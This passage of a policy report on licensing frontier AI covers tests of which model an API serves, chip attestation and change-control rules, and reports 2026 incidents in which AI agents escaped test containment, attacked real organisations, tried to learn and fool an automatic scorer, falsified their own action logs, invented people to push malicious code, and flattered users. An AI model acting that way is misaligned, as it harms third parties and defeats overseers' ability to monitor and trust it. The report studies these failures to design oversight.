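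The most promising recent test measures how surprising each answer would be if the claimed model had written it. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, run a trusted copy of the model over the answer and find the probability it would have given each token. A token's surprisal, s, is the negative logarithm of that probability. The copy also gives the surprisal to expect at that point, H, and its variance, σ². The score for the whole answer is

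z = Σ(s − H) / √Σσ²

so an answer typical of the claimed model scores near zero. Honest operators use different settings, which move all the scores together. The test removes most of this shift by choosing the temperature (the setting for how random the model's word choice is) that brings the total score closest to zero. It then counts the answers that still score above 3. To decide how many to allow, Mei and colleagues had the genuine model produce answers under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. The limit came to between five and eight answers out of 200, depending on the model and the type of request.

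Mei and colleagues tried the test on 26 services that appeared to be honest, using two openly available models. The false-alarm rate was below 1 percent for 23 of the services and 6.9 percent for the worst. When the genuine model gave 90 percent of the answers and a substitute gave the rest, the test used 200 requests and caught the substitution at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. An audit took two to eight minutes on one graphics chip and cost less than $0.16 in API charges. Versions of model equality testing and another older test caught none of the 10 percent substitutions, though Mei and colleagues had adapted both to fit their comparison.

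The weakest results matter most for licensing because they involve the previous release of the same model, which an inspector would look for after an unapproved update. When the old release gave 10 percent of the answers and the answers were short, the test detected it 33 or 42 percent of the time, depending on which company served the old release. With long answers from the developer's own platform, the test never detected the old release at 10 percent of the answers, and detected it only 7 percent of the time at 25 percent. The test also failed to detect heavily compressed models when the answers were short.

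Because audits are cheap, an inspector can repeat them. If each audit catches 33 percent of cheats, five independent audits would catch about 86 percent. But if each also has a 3.5 percent false-alarm rate, the chance of wrongly flagging an honest service at least once rises to about 16 percent. A flag is therefore a good reason to inspect but not proof of a breach. It also doesn't show what changed. One service ran the claimed model but added its own standing instructions, and the test flagged it in 79 percent of audits with short answers and 99 percent with long ones. Such flags might be useful if the licence fixes the configuration.

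The test needs a copy of the model's weights, which developers of closed models keep secret. The regulator could ask the developer to keep a sealed copy of the approved version on a machine that an inspector can use but not copy from. The inspector would still have to know that the sealed copy is the version the developer originally tested.

### A signed statement from the chip

Hardware attestation is another way to tell what is running. Some processors have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, whose contents the machine's operator can't secretly read or change. A check on a licensed model could work like this.

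1. The regulator approves a version, and the developer computes a hash of its weights and software. A hash is a short string of characters that changes completely if anyone alters even one number in the original.
2. When a server starts, the chip computes the hash of what it has actually loaded.
3. The inspector sends the server a new random number. The chip signs the hash and the number together, using a secret key that only the chip holds.
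4. The inspector confirms with the manufacturer's certificate that the signature is genuine and compares the hash with the approved one. The random number prevents the operator from sending an old statement.

Cai and colleagues measured how much the protection slowed a small model running on one Nvidia H100 chip. With 64 requests at once, the protected server produced 943 tokens a second instead of 971, a loss of about 3 percent. With a single request, the loss was about 15 percent. The smaller figure is more relevant to a commercial service, which handles many requests at once, but the loss may be different for a frontier model spread across many chips.

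Attestation can detect changes, including compression, that are too small for any statistical test to detect. Its main limits are that the inspector has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and the developer has to install the system and let someone verify the software behind the hash. A signed statement also covers only the server that produced it, so a developer could run ninety attested servers and ten unattested ones. Customers' software could guard against this by rejecting any answer without a valid signature, but nobody would check signatures when the developer uses the model internally.

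Google's cloud offers protected machines, but Ansari found that none of the four companies attests to the model behind its API. He thinks they could within two or three years. A mathematical proof could also show that a particular model produced a particular answer, without requiring trust in a chip. Such proofs take far too much computing for large models, and Ansari expects them to become practical in roughly five to ten years.

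### Measurements tied to one claim

An inspector who knows what is running still doesn't know whether the safety case is right about it. UL 4600, a safety standard for driverless vehicles and other autonomous products, uses safety performance indicators to check this. An indicator is a measured value with a threshold, tied to one claim in the safety case. If the value crosses the threshold, the claim is false.

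Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, point out that a claim can fail without its indicator crossing the threshold. The standard distinguishes lagging indicators, such as collisions, from leading ones, such as an unexpected number of emergency stops, which can give a warning before anyone is hurt. It doesn't accept lagging indicators alone, and it requires companies to record which configuration each measurement came from, because good results from an earlier version could otherwise hide bad results from the current one.

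For the coding agent, one claim is that staff stop or clear every alert within 30 minutes. A single alert still open after 31 minutes disproves it. A leading indicator might be the number of alerts waiting per staff member, which would rise before anyone missed the deadline.

Claims about rates are harder to disprove. Eight blocked attempts in a month would be strong evidence against the rate that the coding agent's safety case assumes, but they could still happen by chance. The licence could require the developer to reduce use while it investigates. Car makers have similar options, which Ratiu and colleagues say range from lowering speeds to taking the whole fleet off the road.

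Ratiu and colleagues, several of whom worked for companies in the Volkswagen group, also list ways the method can fail. A safety case may have too many claims to measure them all, and a warning may come too late. They suggest monitoring the indicators themselves. For example, an accident that no indicator predicted shows that the set is inadequate. This works better for cars than for the coding agent, because a crash is hard to miss, while the developer may never hear that a criminal used the agent to break into a company.

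### A numerical limit on Meta's advertising

The United States has already applied a binding numerical measure to a deployed algorithm, through a lawsuit rather than a licence. In June 2022 the government alleged that Meta's system for choosing who sees housing advertisements discriminated against Facebook users by race, sex and other characteristics. The parties settled within days. The Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc. (S.D.N.Y.)* records a penalty of $115,054, then the maximum under the Fair Housing Act, and a requirement that Meta build a system to reduce such disparities.

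The parties agreed the numbers in January 2023. For each advertisement, Meta compares the people who were eligible to see it with those who saw it, by sex and by estimated race or ethnicity. The difference, called the variance, is roughly the share of views that would have to move from one group to another for the two audiences to match. The settlement sets the share of advertisements that must have a variance of no more than 10 percent, and a lower share that must be within 5 percent, but it doesn't limit the variance of any single advertisement.

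Meta had to report every four months, and an outside reviewer, the consultancy Guidehouse, checked the results. Meta proposed the firm and the government agreed. The Justice Department said the court would settle any dispute over what information Meta had to provide, and would keep oversight until 27 June 2026. The table shows results from two of the reviews, for advertisements with more than 1,000 views.

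| Measure | Required share | September to December 2023 | May to August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance up to 10% | 91.7% | 94.8% | 95.1% |
| Sex, variance up to 5% | 84.5% | 86.9% | 89.0% |
| Race or ethnicity, variance up to 10% | 81.0% | 82.3% | 85.5% |
| Race or ethnicity, variance up to 5% | 61.0% | 63.4% | 68.8% |

Meta passed every test. It also met all the slightly lower targets set for all advertisements with at least 300 views. No target covered advertisements with fewer views. The calculation also left out some views when Meta didn't know the user's sex or location, or when an area or audience was too small. Guidehouse concluded that these omissions were not large enough to change the result.

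Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (March 2024) found no difference between its own figures and Meta's. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because Guidehouse calculated its figures from totals that Meta supplied. It had no data on individual users, so it could confirm Meta's arithmetic but not trace the totals back to the people who saw the advertisements. To examine the steps that produced the totals, Guidehouse created ten days of artificial data and studied how Meta's method handled them.

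While looking into the results from the artificial data, Meta discovered that its live system had been drawing smaller samples of eligible users than intended. In late 2023, about 10 percent of samples had less than three-quarters of the requested number of users, although Meta had designed the system to raise an alert at 1 percent. Meta had sampling data for only five weeks of the four-month period, so Guidehouse extrapolated to the rest and concluded that Meta had still met the targets. Guidehouse's October 2024 report found that the sampling software was again performing as expected.

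An AI regulator could copy much of this, especially the combination of fixed formulas, regular reports, an outside reviewer and a court to settle disputes over access. It should probably require records of individual runs so that the reviewer can check the totals. The analogy is weakest for rare disasters, because there are too few to estimate a rate precisely. Meta shows enough housing advertisements in four months to estimate a percentage precisely, but if the coding agent's safety case is right, successful attacks should average less than one a year. Meta's arrangement is therefore better suited to frequent events, such as blocked attempts or late responses to alerts.

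### Privacy and trade secrets

Customers have good reasons to object to this much record-keeping. A bank's prompts may contain client data, and a law firm's may be privileged. A count of runs answers part of the objection, since nobody has to read the content to produce it. But misuse spread over many sessions may be detectable only by comparing their content.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both proposed storing that content with the customer. Under Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it planned to introduce in phases from autumn 2026, customers can keep the data in their own cloud accounts. Automated systems search a rolling window of activity and send warnings to the customer, so Anthropic's staff don't need to read anything. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a similar system, but OpenAI also receives a limited signal about the type of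 activity and can use it to decide whether to act against an account.

OpenAI's version is better for a regulator because someone other than the customer learns of the warning. In both versions, though, the customer may hold the only copy of the evidence and may also be the one who broke the rules. A licence could require customers to keep flagged content for a set time and hand it over when lawfully ordered to. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by the OpenAI engineer Tetali, lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems with such systems.

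Developers similarly object to revealing their own secrets, because run counts show how well a product sells and weights are extremely valuable. A hash reveals neither sales nor weights, and an outside reviewer can see sales figures under a duty of confidence and report only whether the developer stayed below the cap. The regulator loses information each time it accepts less than the full record, as the Meta reviews show. It could reasonably accept totals for routine reports if it kept the power to demand individual records whenever a planted run went missing or a model-identity test flagged a problem.

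## Where have real systems departed from what was assumed?

In 2026, several AI companies discovered that their models had been running under conditions quite different from those the companies had assumed. Most of these systems were in tests and none had a licence, so nobody breached a licence condition. The cases are still evidence of how an assumption fails and how long the failure can last.

### Agents that could reach each other

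In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. Most of the trouble came from an internal research model that the company never intended to release, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company ran the test without its product safeguards because it wanted to measure the models' full ability. The test was therefore safe only if the agents were isolated, and OpenAI assumed that they could not reach the internet or one another.

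The agents needed to install software packages, so OpenAI gave them access to a shared internal server that could download from the internet. Agents found ways to use this server to leave notes for each other and to contact outside addresses. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the resulting message board between 8 and 13 July. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, where agents obtained some private data and passwords for production systems.

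Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Of the tasks discussed on the message board, 93 percent were among those 198.

It is hard to say how long the failure went unnoticed, because people at OpenAI noticed parts of it early. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* gives these dates:

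- **12 May:** During a training run, an agent leaves the first message on the server.
- **26 May:** Agents reach the internet through the server. Around this time, an internal team sees both the messages and the forbidden internet access.
- **27 June:** A security alert leads staff to the hacking test. The on-call team advises that there is no need to stop it.
- **5 July:** After the server fails, staff find that someone has taken administrator control of it. They rebuild it, and testing resumes on 7 July.
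- **8 July:** Agents get back onto the internet and start a new message board.
- **11 to 13 July:** Agents break into Hugging Face.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face discloses the attack.
- **20 July:** OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible, a day after another security alert.

OpenAI linked its agents to the attack 55 days after the first successful connection, and the victim disclosed the attack first. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the technical report that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them, and the dates support this. The people who led the response in early July did not understand what the message board meant, although colleagues had seen it in May.

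OpenAI has since removed the package server from that research environment, tightened its network controls and shut down the family of research models. It also requires automated monitoring of the models' written reasoning whenever it tests a tool-using model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol or trains one by reinforcement learning. Previously, OpenAI focused its monitoring on internal deployments and large training runs, which it considered the highest risk, and the monitors did not run on these tests. The company says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI improved its monitoring with hindsight from the incident. Despite the changes, another internal model briefly gained limited internet access in September.

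Wijk and colleagues also found that some agents tried to falsify the records of their own actions. The team found small false entries in about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its scorers and monitors see. The two statements may refer to different copies of the record. Wijk and colleagues spent only six days at OpenAI and did not check the company's report, so their work doesn't settle the matter. A regulator who relies on logs should prefer ones that the agent cannot access.

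### Test environments left open

OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, and Anthropic began searching its own hacking tests two days later. These came from Irregular, an outside testing company. Anthropic assumed that the tests had no internet connection and told the models so in its instructions. But a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

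Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations. In the most serious incident, a fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. Claude attacked the real company in four runs of the test and got into a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In another incident, a model published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems during the hour or so that it was available.

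The earliest of these incidents dated from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic found the incidents within a day of starting to look. The two victims it managed to contact had not noticed anything, so the lack of complaints was not evidence that the tests were sealed.

Anthropic's first account was wrong about the number of incidents and partly wrong about their cause. The company had searched 141,006 runs but missed a set that also had internet access. In August it found a fourth incident, from January. In a later assessment, Anthropic reported searching about 481 million transcripts and finding no other cases as serious.

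In July, Anthropic had also explained the incidents mainly as an operational failure, in which the models believed the real systems were part of the exercise. It now thinks the models were too willing to interpret the evidence that way. Researchers restarted one model, Mythos 5, from points in its original run and added clues that the systems were real. Its behaviour changed little until the evidence was unambiguous. A rule requiring quick incident reports should therefore also require a corrected report later.

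Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and has resumed them under new rules. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), testers should verify before every evaluation that the environment is sealed, confirm that the task can be solved, and monitor the model's actions live. They should also phrase limits as instructions, because "You should not access the internet" still applies if the connection turns out to be open, whereas "you do not have internet access" would be false. The company admits that its earlier monitoring programme had missed evaluations, especially those run by outsiders.

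Meta made the same assumption about a test run by Irregular. It said in a statement that a misconfiguration by Irregular had inadvertently given Meta's model internet access, and that the model exploited a weakness in another company's service (The Star, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). According to one unnamed source in Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, the model also changed the company's internal systems. Mann's report made the case public in early August, and Meta then confirmed it to Fortune (2026). Meta said it was investigating. In a letter about the incident, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure duties.

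Press coverage quoted by Willison (2026) reports that Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May, again during a test that Irregular ran. Google confirmed this only after Meta's case became public, at least two months after the break-ins, though Google may have known sooner.

One contractor ran the tests for all three companies, so these cases may well share a cause. That makes them weaker evidence than the same number of independent cases. They show that a developer can be wrong about how its own system is configured when somebody else sets it up.

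### An experiment with the internet on

In AISI's July 2026 case, by contrast, the internet connection was deliberate. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to break into simulated networks. AISI gave the agents internet access, partly to let them download tools, and switched off the developers' classifiers for hacking requests. It assumed that the agents would not use the connection against real people.

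In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to argue for it. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

The activity began on 25 July. AISI's general security monitoring detected it on 28 July, when data left a test system through a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI says it had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier models and did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved. It now requires a specific reason for allowing internet access and is introducing monitoring that can block an action during a run.

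Nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or about one in five, included an unsanctioned action, but it would be wrong to apply that rate to public use. Customers cannot buy either model in the configuration AISI tested. The runs were not independent, because some agents reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind, and most of the actions belonged to a single line of activity. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe that the task had no legitimate solution, although agents misbehaved in other runs where they had everything they needed.

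OpenAI's later experiments suggest that configuration can matter a great deal. When OpenAI repeated the ExploitGym test with the software and standing instructions from its products, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. These results are preliminary, come from a different test, and don't show that public versions never behave this way. AISI says only that it has no clear indication of similar activity outside testing.

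### An update to a public product

The one case in a public product is older, from April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI assumed that users would notice only a subtle improvement, but the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users and could reinforce their anger or encourage impulsive decisions.

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how OpenAI's checks failed to catch sycophancy in a new version of its model. The new version did well on the standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and relied on the positive results. One likely cause of the sycophancy was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers.

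The company finished releasing the update on 25 April. Users' complaints and its own monitoring made the problem clear within about two days, and it began to withdraw the update on 28 April. It then promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the test scores are good.

The illustrative licence for the coding agent would not have covered a change like this, because it fixes the version of the classifier but not of the model.

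### Conditions that could have exposed the problems sooner

The table suggests a condition for each case. The dates assume that somebody checked the record immediately.

| Case | Condition | Evidence of a breach | Earliest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | No connections to unapproved addresses, either from the test environment or from any service it can use | A request from the package server to an unapproved address | 26 May, 55 days before OpenAI linked its agents to the attack |
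| Anthropic, Meta and Google | An attempt to reach the internet from inside the environment must fail before each evaluation | A successful connection | Before the first affected run |
| AISI | Internet use only for downloads from named sites | A message or upload to any other site | 25 July, three days before the alert |
| GPT-4o | A written answer to every tester's objection before an update | A missing answer | Before the release |

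The first condition is stricter than the one in the illustrative licence, which covers only connections from the code environment to addresses outside an approved list. OpenAI's package server would have been on that list, so an inspector could have read a log of the agents' connections, seen only permitted traffic to the server, and missed the whole incident. The log also has to cover the shared service's own connections.

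A log is also of little use unless someone has to act on it. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, OpenAI's staff traced an alert to the test and decided to let the test continue. A licence could require the developer to stop a run after any confirmed failure of isolation, and to restart it only with approval from someone outside the team running the test.

Monitoring a model's reasoning is a weaker safeguard than logging its connections, because a log records contact with an outside address whatever the model believed. When Anthropic ran its new monitors on the old transcripts, those that review a run afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat the systems as simulated. The new live monitors did catch such behaviour reliably.

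The condition for GPT-4o is the least certain to work. It would have forced OpenAI to answer the testers, but OpenAI could have replied that the numbers looked good. A mandatory sycophancy test would have been better, but a regulator could have included one only if someone had thought of it beforehand.

### Internal use falls outside a release licence

A licence for public release would have covered only one of these cases, the GPT-4o update. OpenAI would never have sought one for its internal research model. Anthropic's incidents happened during its pre-release tests, and AISI used a configuration that no customer could buy. Even a licence for GPT-5.6 Sol would have described the version on sale, with its safeguards on, but OpenAI tested it without them.

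To cover such cases, a legislature would have to require permission to run a sufficiently capable model, even inside the company that built it. The conditions would also have to differ from those for a product. A condition such as "classifier on for all traffic" would prohibit tests of what a model can do without its safeguards, which a safety case may need. A better condition might allow the developer to switch the safeguards off only in an environment that an independent tester has tried and failed to escape. Anthropic already says that testing without safeguards is safe only with proper containment. Tests that need the internet, like AISI's, would require separate permission and live monitoring.

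A release licence could have some indirect influence, because the regulator could refuse to accept test results unless the developer shows that it contained the tests properly. That would give a company a reason to check its contractors, but it wouldn't affect models the company plans to keep for itself.

The disclosed cases also do not show how often systems depart from what was assumed, because a company that has never searched for cases has none to disclose. Companies found more cases once they had a reason to look. Anthropic searched because of OpenAI's disclosure, and Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second testing organisation announced further cases on the same day as AISI.

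The available counts cannot be compared because they measure different things. Anthropic's first search looked for break-ins across many different tests and found six affected runs among 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. AISI counted any unsanctioned action in a single hard exercise with the internet on, and found 10 affected runs among 122, or about 1 in 12. Neither rate describes ordinary customer use. To estimate a rate, a regulator would need companies to search on a fixed schedule, use the same definitions, and report the searches that found nothing.

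## When may a licensed system change without new approval?

The illustrative licence for the coding agent fixes the classifier's version but lets the developer replace the model. Adding the model version to the licence would bring an update like GPT-4o's under review, but the developer would then also need approval to correct a fault in the model. If the developer updates the agent every month and each approval takes three months, customers are always about three updates behind, possibly with security flaws the developer already knows how to fix. A licence that allows any update avoids this delay, but customers may soon be using a system that the safety case doesn't describe.

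Change control rules set out which changes a licence holder may make alone and which need new approval. American nuclear and medical device regulators have working versions, and the European Union has written one for AI. All three mainly cover changes to the system itself. The rules for rocket launches and air permits are better guides for handling increased use.

### Eight criteria for a nuclear plant

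Nuclear plants run for decades, and their operators often replace parts and rewrite procedures. Under section 50.59 of the US nuclear rules, an operator may make a change without new approval if it needs no amendment to the operating limits in the licence and meets none of eight criteria. To apply the criteria, the operator compares the change with the plant's safety analysis report, which serves much the same purpose as a safety case. The table paraphrases the criteria in eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments* and adds a rough counterpart for the coding agent.

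| The operator needs approval if the change would | Counterpart for the coding agent |
|---|---|
| Make an accident already analysed more than minimally more frequent | The agent tries to break into computers more often |
| Make safety equipment more than minimally likelier to malfunction | The classifier crashes more often |
| More than minimally worsen the consequences of an analysed accident | An agent that gets past the classifier can do more damage |
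| More than minimally worsen the consequences of a malfunction | More runs go unscreened during a classifier outage |
| Make a different type of accident possible | The agent can now delete a customer's data |
| Make possible a malfunction with a different result | A crashed classifier used to block all traffic and now lets it through |
| Exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier against the release of radioactive material | The classifier blocks only requests with a higher danger score |
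| Depart from the method of evaluation in the safety analysis | The developer measures break-in attempts with a different test |

Four of the criteria allow a minimal increase in risk. The criteria on new types of accident and new results of a malfunction do not, because nobody has analysed those events. An operator may change its method of evaluation without new approval only if the results stay essentially the same or are more conservative, or if the regulator has already approved the new method for that purpose.

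The rule also covers procedures, including the response times the analysis assumes. Giving the coding agent's staff two hours instead of 30 minutes to deal with an alert would count as a change. Experiments outside the analysed conditions have to meet the same criteria. A similar rule for internal use of AI would have required OpenAI to evaluate its hacking test before switching off the safeguards.

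The operator judges for itself whether a change meets the criteria. It must write down its reasons and send the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) a summary at least every 24 months. A frontier developer may replace its model several times in that period, so an AI licence should require a report on the day of each change.

### How small is a minimal increase?

When the NRC wrote the current criteria in 1999, its staff proposed that an increase in the consequences of an accident would be minimal if it used up no more than 10 percent of the gap between the calculated value and the regulatory guideline. They proposed a stricter limit for some cases. The NRC's advisers objected that nobody had properly justified the 10 percent figure, although staff and industry both agreed on it.

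The same test would let the coding agent's risk nearly double without new approval. Its safety case puts the expected number of successful attempts at 0.37 a year and claims fewer than one, which leaves a gap of 0.63. A tenth of that is 0.063, so the developer could let the expected number rise to about 0.43. It could then make another change and use a tenth of what remains. Seven such changes would use just over half of the original gap and bring the expected number to about 0.70.

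The nuclear rule allows some of this drift because it counts the operator's earlier changes as part of the safety analysis report. An AI licence could avoid it by requiring that every change be compared with the version the regulator last approved.

The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a rule proposed in July 2026, would rely more on calculated risk. An operator could use changes in the calculated frequency of core damage and of a large early release of radiation to show that an increase is minimal, but only for the criteria on how often accidents and malfunctions happen. The operator's risk model would have to cover the operator's change fully, and the NRC must have accepted the model in an earlier application. The operator would also have to preserve safety margins and layers of protection.

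A second part of the proposal would let operators change their methods of analysis without approval if they follow a checking process that the NRC has approved for that method. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026) gives 31 August as the deadline for comments. The NRC's chairman hoped the commission would review a final rule around the end of the year or early in 2027, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*.

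In 1997 the NRC's staff decided that an operator judging a change must analyse the plant before and after it with the same method. This applies directly to AI. The news reports that compared GPT-6 Astra's puzzle score with GPT-5.6 Sol's made the mistake of comparing results from different methods, because the two models had run with different software.

### Changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a manufacturer seek approval for future changes at the same time as the device. Congress wrote this arrangement, called a predetermined change control plan, into law in December 2022. FDA's 2024 guidance for AI devices gives a plan three parts:

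- a description of each planned change
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing the new version, with the results it must achieve
- an assessment of the benefits and risks, including the combined effect of several changes.

If the new version passes, the manufacturer may release it without another application. If it fails, the plan gives no permission to release it.

An early example is Caption Guidance, which FDA authorised with such a plan in February 2020. The software tells a nurse or doctor how to move an ultrasound probe to get a usable picture of the heart. In one of the studies behind the decision, five cardiologists judged the quality of pictures taken by eight nurses who were not ultrasound specialists. In an invented example, a plan for such software might allow retraining on pictures from more patients if the new version did at least as well on a fixed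 set of test cases. The plan could not allow the software to be extended from heart to lung imaging, because a plan has to keep the device within its intended use.

FDA recommends that a plan cover a small number of specific changes, so "general improvements to the model" would be too vague. By law, a company that wants to show its device is equivalent to an existing one must compare it with the version FDA reviewed, not a version later changed under a plan.

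A plan works best for software with one job and a measurable right answer. Cardiologists can judge whether an image is usable, and each test case yields a result. But the coding agent does thousands of different jobs, and its safety case concerns an event that occurs less than once a year. A plan could set a pass mark for common faults, but a new version could meet it and still be more dangerous than the old one in rare cases.

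The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to the AI systems it classes as high-risk. Once the Act's duties for these systems apply, a provider will need a new conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification". This means a change that alters the system's intended purpose, or one that the first assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance. For systems that continue to learn in use, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented do not count as substantial modifications. A customer who substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties, which could happen if the customer, rather than the developer, adds a new tool.

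The exemption is looser than the FDA's. The provider must describe the planned changes in detail and explain how it will keep the system compliant, but the Act doesn't expressly require a pass mark for each change. For most high-risk uses, the provider carries out the assessment itself, so a new assessment may involve no outside approval.

### Raising a usage limit

A licence holder may also want to use its system more than the licence allows. In 2022, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses rocket launches, completed an environmental assessment for SpaceX's Texas site that covered up to five launches a year of Starship on its Super Heavy booster. To launch more often, SpaceX needed a change to its licence, and the FAA had to review the environmental effects first.

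FAA's *Executive Summary of the Final Tiered Environmental Assessment* (2025) describes the review that raised SpaceX's limit to 25 launches a year, at most three of them at night. The FAA published a draft in July 2024 and a revised draft that November, received more than 12,000 comments, and finished in April 2025. It kept the parts of the 2022 assessment that still applied, such as staffing levels and access restrictions, and reassessed the rest. SpaceX also wanted a booster with about 40 percent more thrust, so the FAA had to assess both changes together. An AI developer could similarly ask for more runs and a new model in one application, and the regulator could then learn little about the risk of the extra runs from tests of the old model.

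A finding that 25 launches a year are acceptable does not extend to a larger number. The FAA's *Mitigated Finding of No Significant Impact and Record of Decision* relied partly on an estimate of 98 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, which was below the relevant threshold. In October 2026, the FAA began reviewing a proposal for up to 456 launches a year. If emissions rose in proportion, they would reach almost 1,800 tons a year.

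The Vanguard USA's *FAA reviews plan for up to 456 Starbase launches a year* reports that the FAA will prepare a full environmental impact statement this time, and that the limit stays at 25 launches a year in the meantime. The analysis assumes that half the launches will be at night. Night launches could therefore rise 76-fold, from three a year to 228, while the total rises 18-fold. An AI regulator should check for the same effect, since a tenfold increase in runs might include a hundredfold increase in long, unsupervised ones.

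SpaceX asked for the higher limits well before it reached the old ones. It flew Starship four times in 2024, when the limit was five, and Asianet Newsable's *SPCX Stock Drops 5%* (2026) puts its record at five flights in a year. Applying early leaves time for a proper review, but the regulator then has no experience of the site at 25 launches a year, let alone 456. An AI developer can add runs much faster than SpaceX can build rockets, so a regulator could raise the limit in smaller steps and require some months of use near each limit before raising it again. The FAA's first increase took about nine months from draft to final assessment. With a similar wait, the developer of a fast-growing AI product would have to apply early or turn customers away.

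### Caps that nobody means to keep

A company can also accept a very low limit to get quick approval, intending to have it raised once the system is running. Hunt and Seitz call this a sham permit. In their example, the owner of a large plant wants to add a 12.5-megawatt generating unit and accepts a limit of 240 hours (ten days) of operation a year. The unit is designed for baseload, meaning it would supply power almost continuously, so EPA would not believe that the owner planned to run it for only ten days a year.

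If EPA can show that the company intended to exceed the limit, it treats the permit as void from the start. The company has then built a major source of pollution without the permit it needed, even if it has not yet run the unit for 240 hours. As evidence of intent, Hunt and Seitz tell officials to check whether the company applied for the larger permit at about the same time, promised a lender more output than its permit allows, or gave shareholders a higher production forecast. Officials can also consider whether the project would be worth running for a year at the permitted level.

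A company's permit is valid if it accepted the limit in good faith, even if it later finds that it cannot keep to it. But if relaxing the limit would make the plant a major source, the full review applies "as though construction had not yet commenced", and the owner may have to fit the best available pollution controls to a finished plant.

Most of this evidence would exist for an AI company too. Suppose the coding agent's developer accepts a cap of 1,000 runs a day to qualify for a shorter review, while its investor presentation forecasts 100,000 and it has already rented the computers to run them. A regulator could reasonably conclude that the cap was a sham. If the developer had honestly expected 1,000 runs and demand turned out higher, the regulator could instead require the full safety case for the higher number, without relaxing it because customers already depend on the product.

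EPA's approach needs one important change for AI, because it could penalise developers who release a system to a few customers and intend from the beginning to exceed the first cap. Expanding in stages is often good practice, since the developer can find problems while few people are exposed to them. The regulator could avoid penalising it by asking for the whole plan at the outset. The developer would state that it wants, for example, 1,000 runs a day now and 100,000 within a year, and the regulator would either assess the larger number or set tests to pass before each increase. The sham rule would then apply only to developers who hide their plans.

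### Five changes to the coding agent

The table applies these rules to five changes the developer might want. In the last column, an increase of up to 10 percent in the assessed risk counts as "minimal". This threshold is arbitrary and only for illustration.

| Change | Under the nuclear criteria | Under a plan approved in advance | Can anyone show that the increase is minimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
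| New weights | Approval, unless the developer can rule out new types of failure | Allowed for a described kind of retraining, if the tests are passed | No, though tests can detect a doubling |
| Access to customers' cloud accounts | Approval, because new types of harm become possible | Allowed only if the plan names the tool and the tests for it | No |
| 50 million tokens per run instead of 10 million | Approval, because the agent may be able to do more damage | Allowed up to the largest budget tested | Only for ability on the tested tasks |
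| A looser classifier threshold | Approval, because it alters a limit on a barrier | Allowed within a stated range, if the catch rate holds | Yes, for attempts like the staged ones |
| Ten times as many runs | Approval, because the expected number of break-ins rises tenfold | Allowed only if the plan sets higher caps | Yes, and it is not minimal |

New weights are the hardest case. The safety case assumes one attempted break-in per million runs, so ten million test runs should produce about ten attempts. If the developer rejects any new model that makes 16 or more, it would reject a model no worse than the old one about 5 percent of the time, and a model that makes attempts twice as often about 84 percent of the time. To detect an increase of only 10 percent about as reliably, the developer would need roughly 640 million test runs, which is more than 17 years of customer use at the assessed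 rate.

The safety case's claim fails if attempts become about 2.7 times as common, and the smaller test, with ten million runs, would still detect an increase of that size about 99 percent of the time. A licence could therefore drop the word "minimal" for new weights and instead require evidence that the claim still holds. Neither test would reveal a new type of failure that the testers hadn't thought to count.

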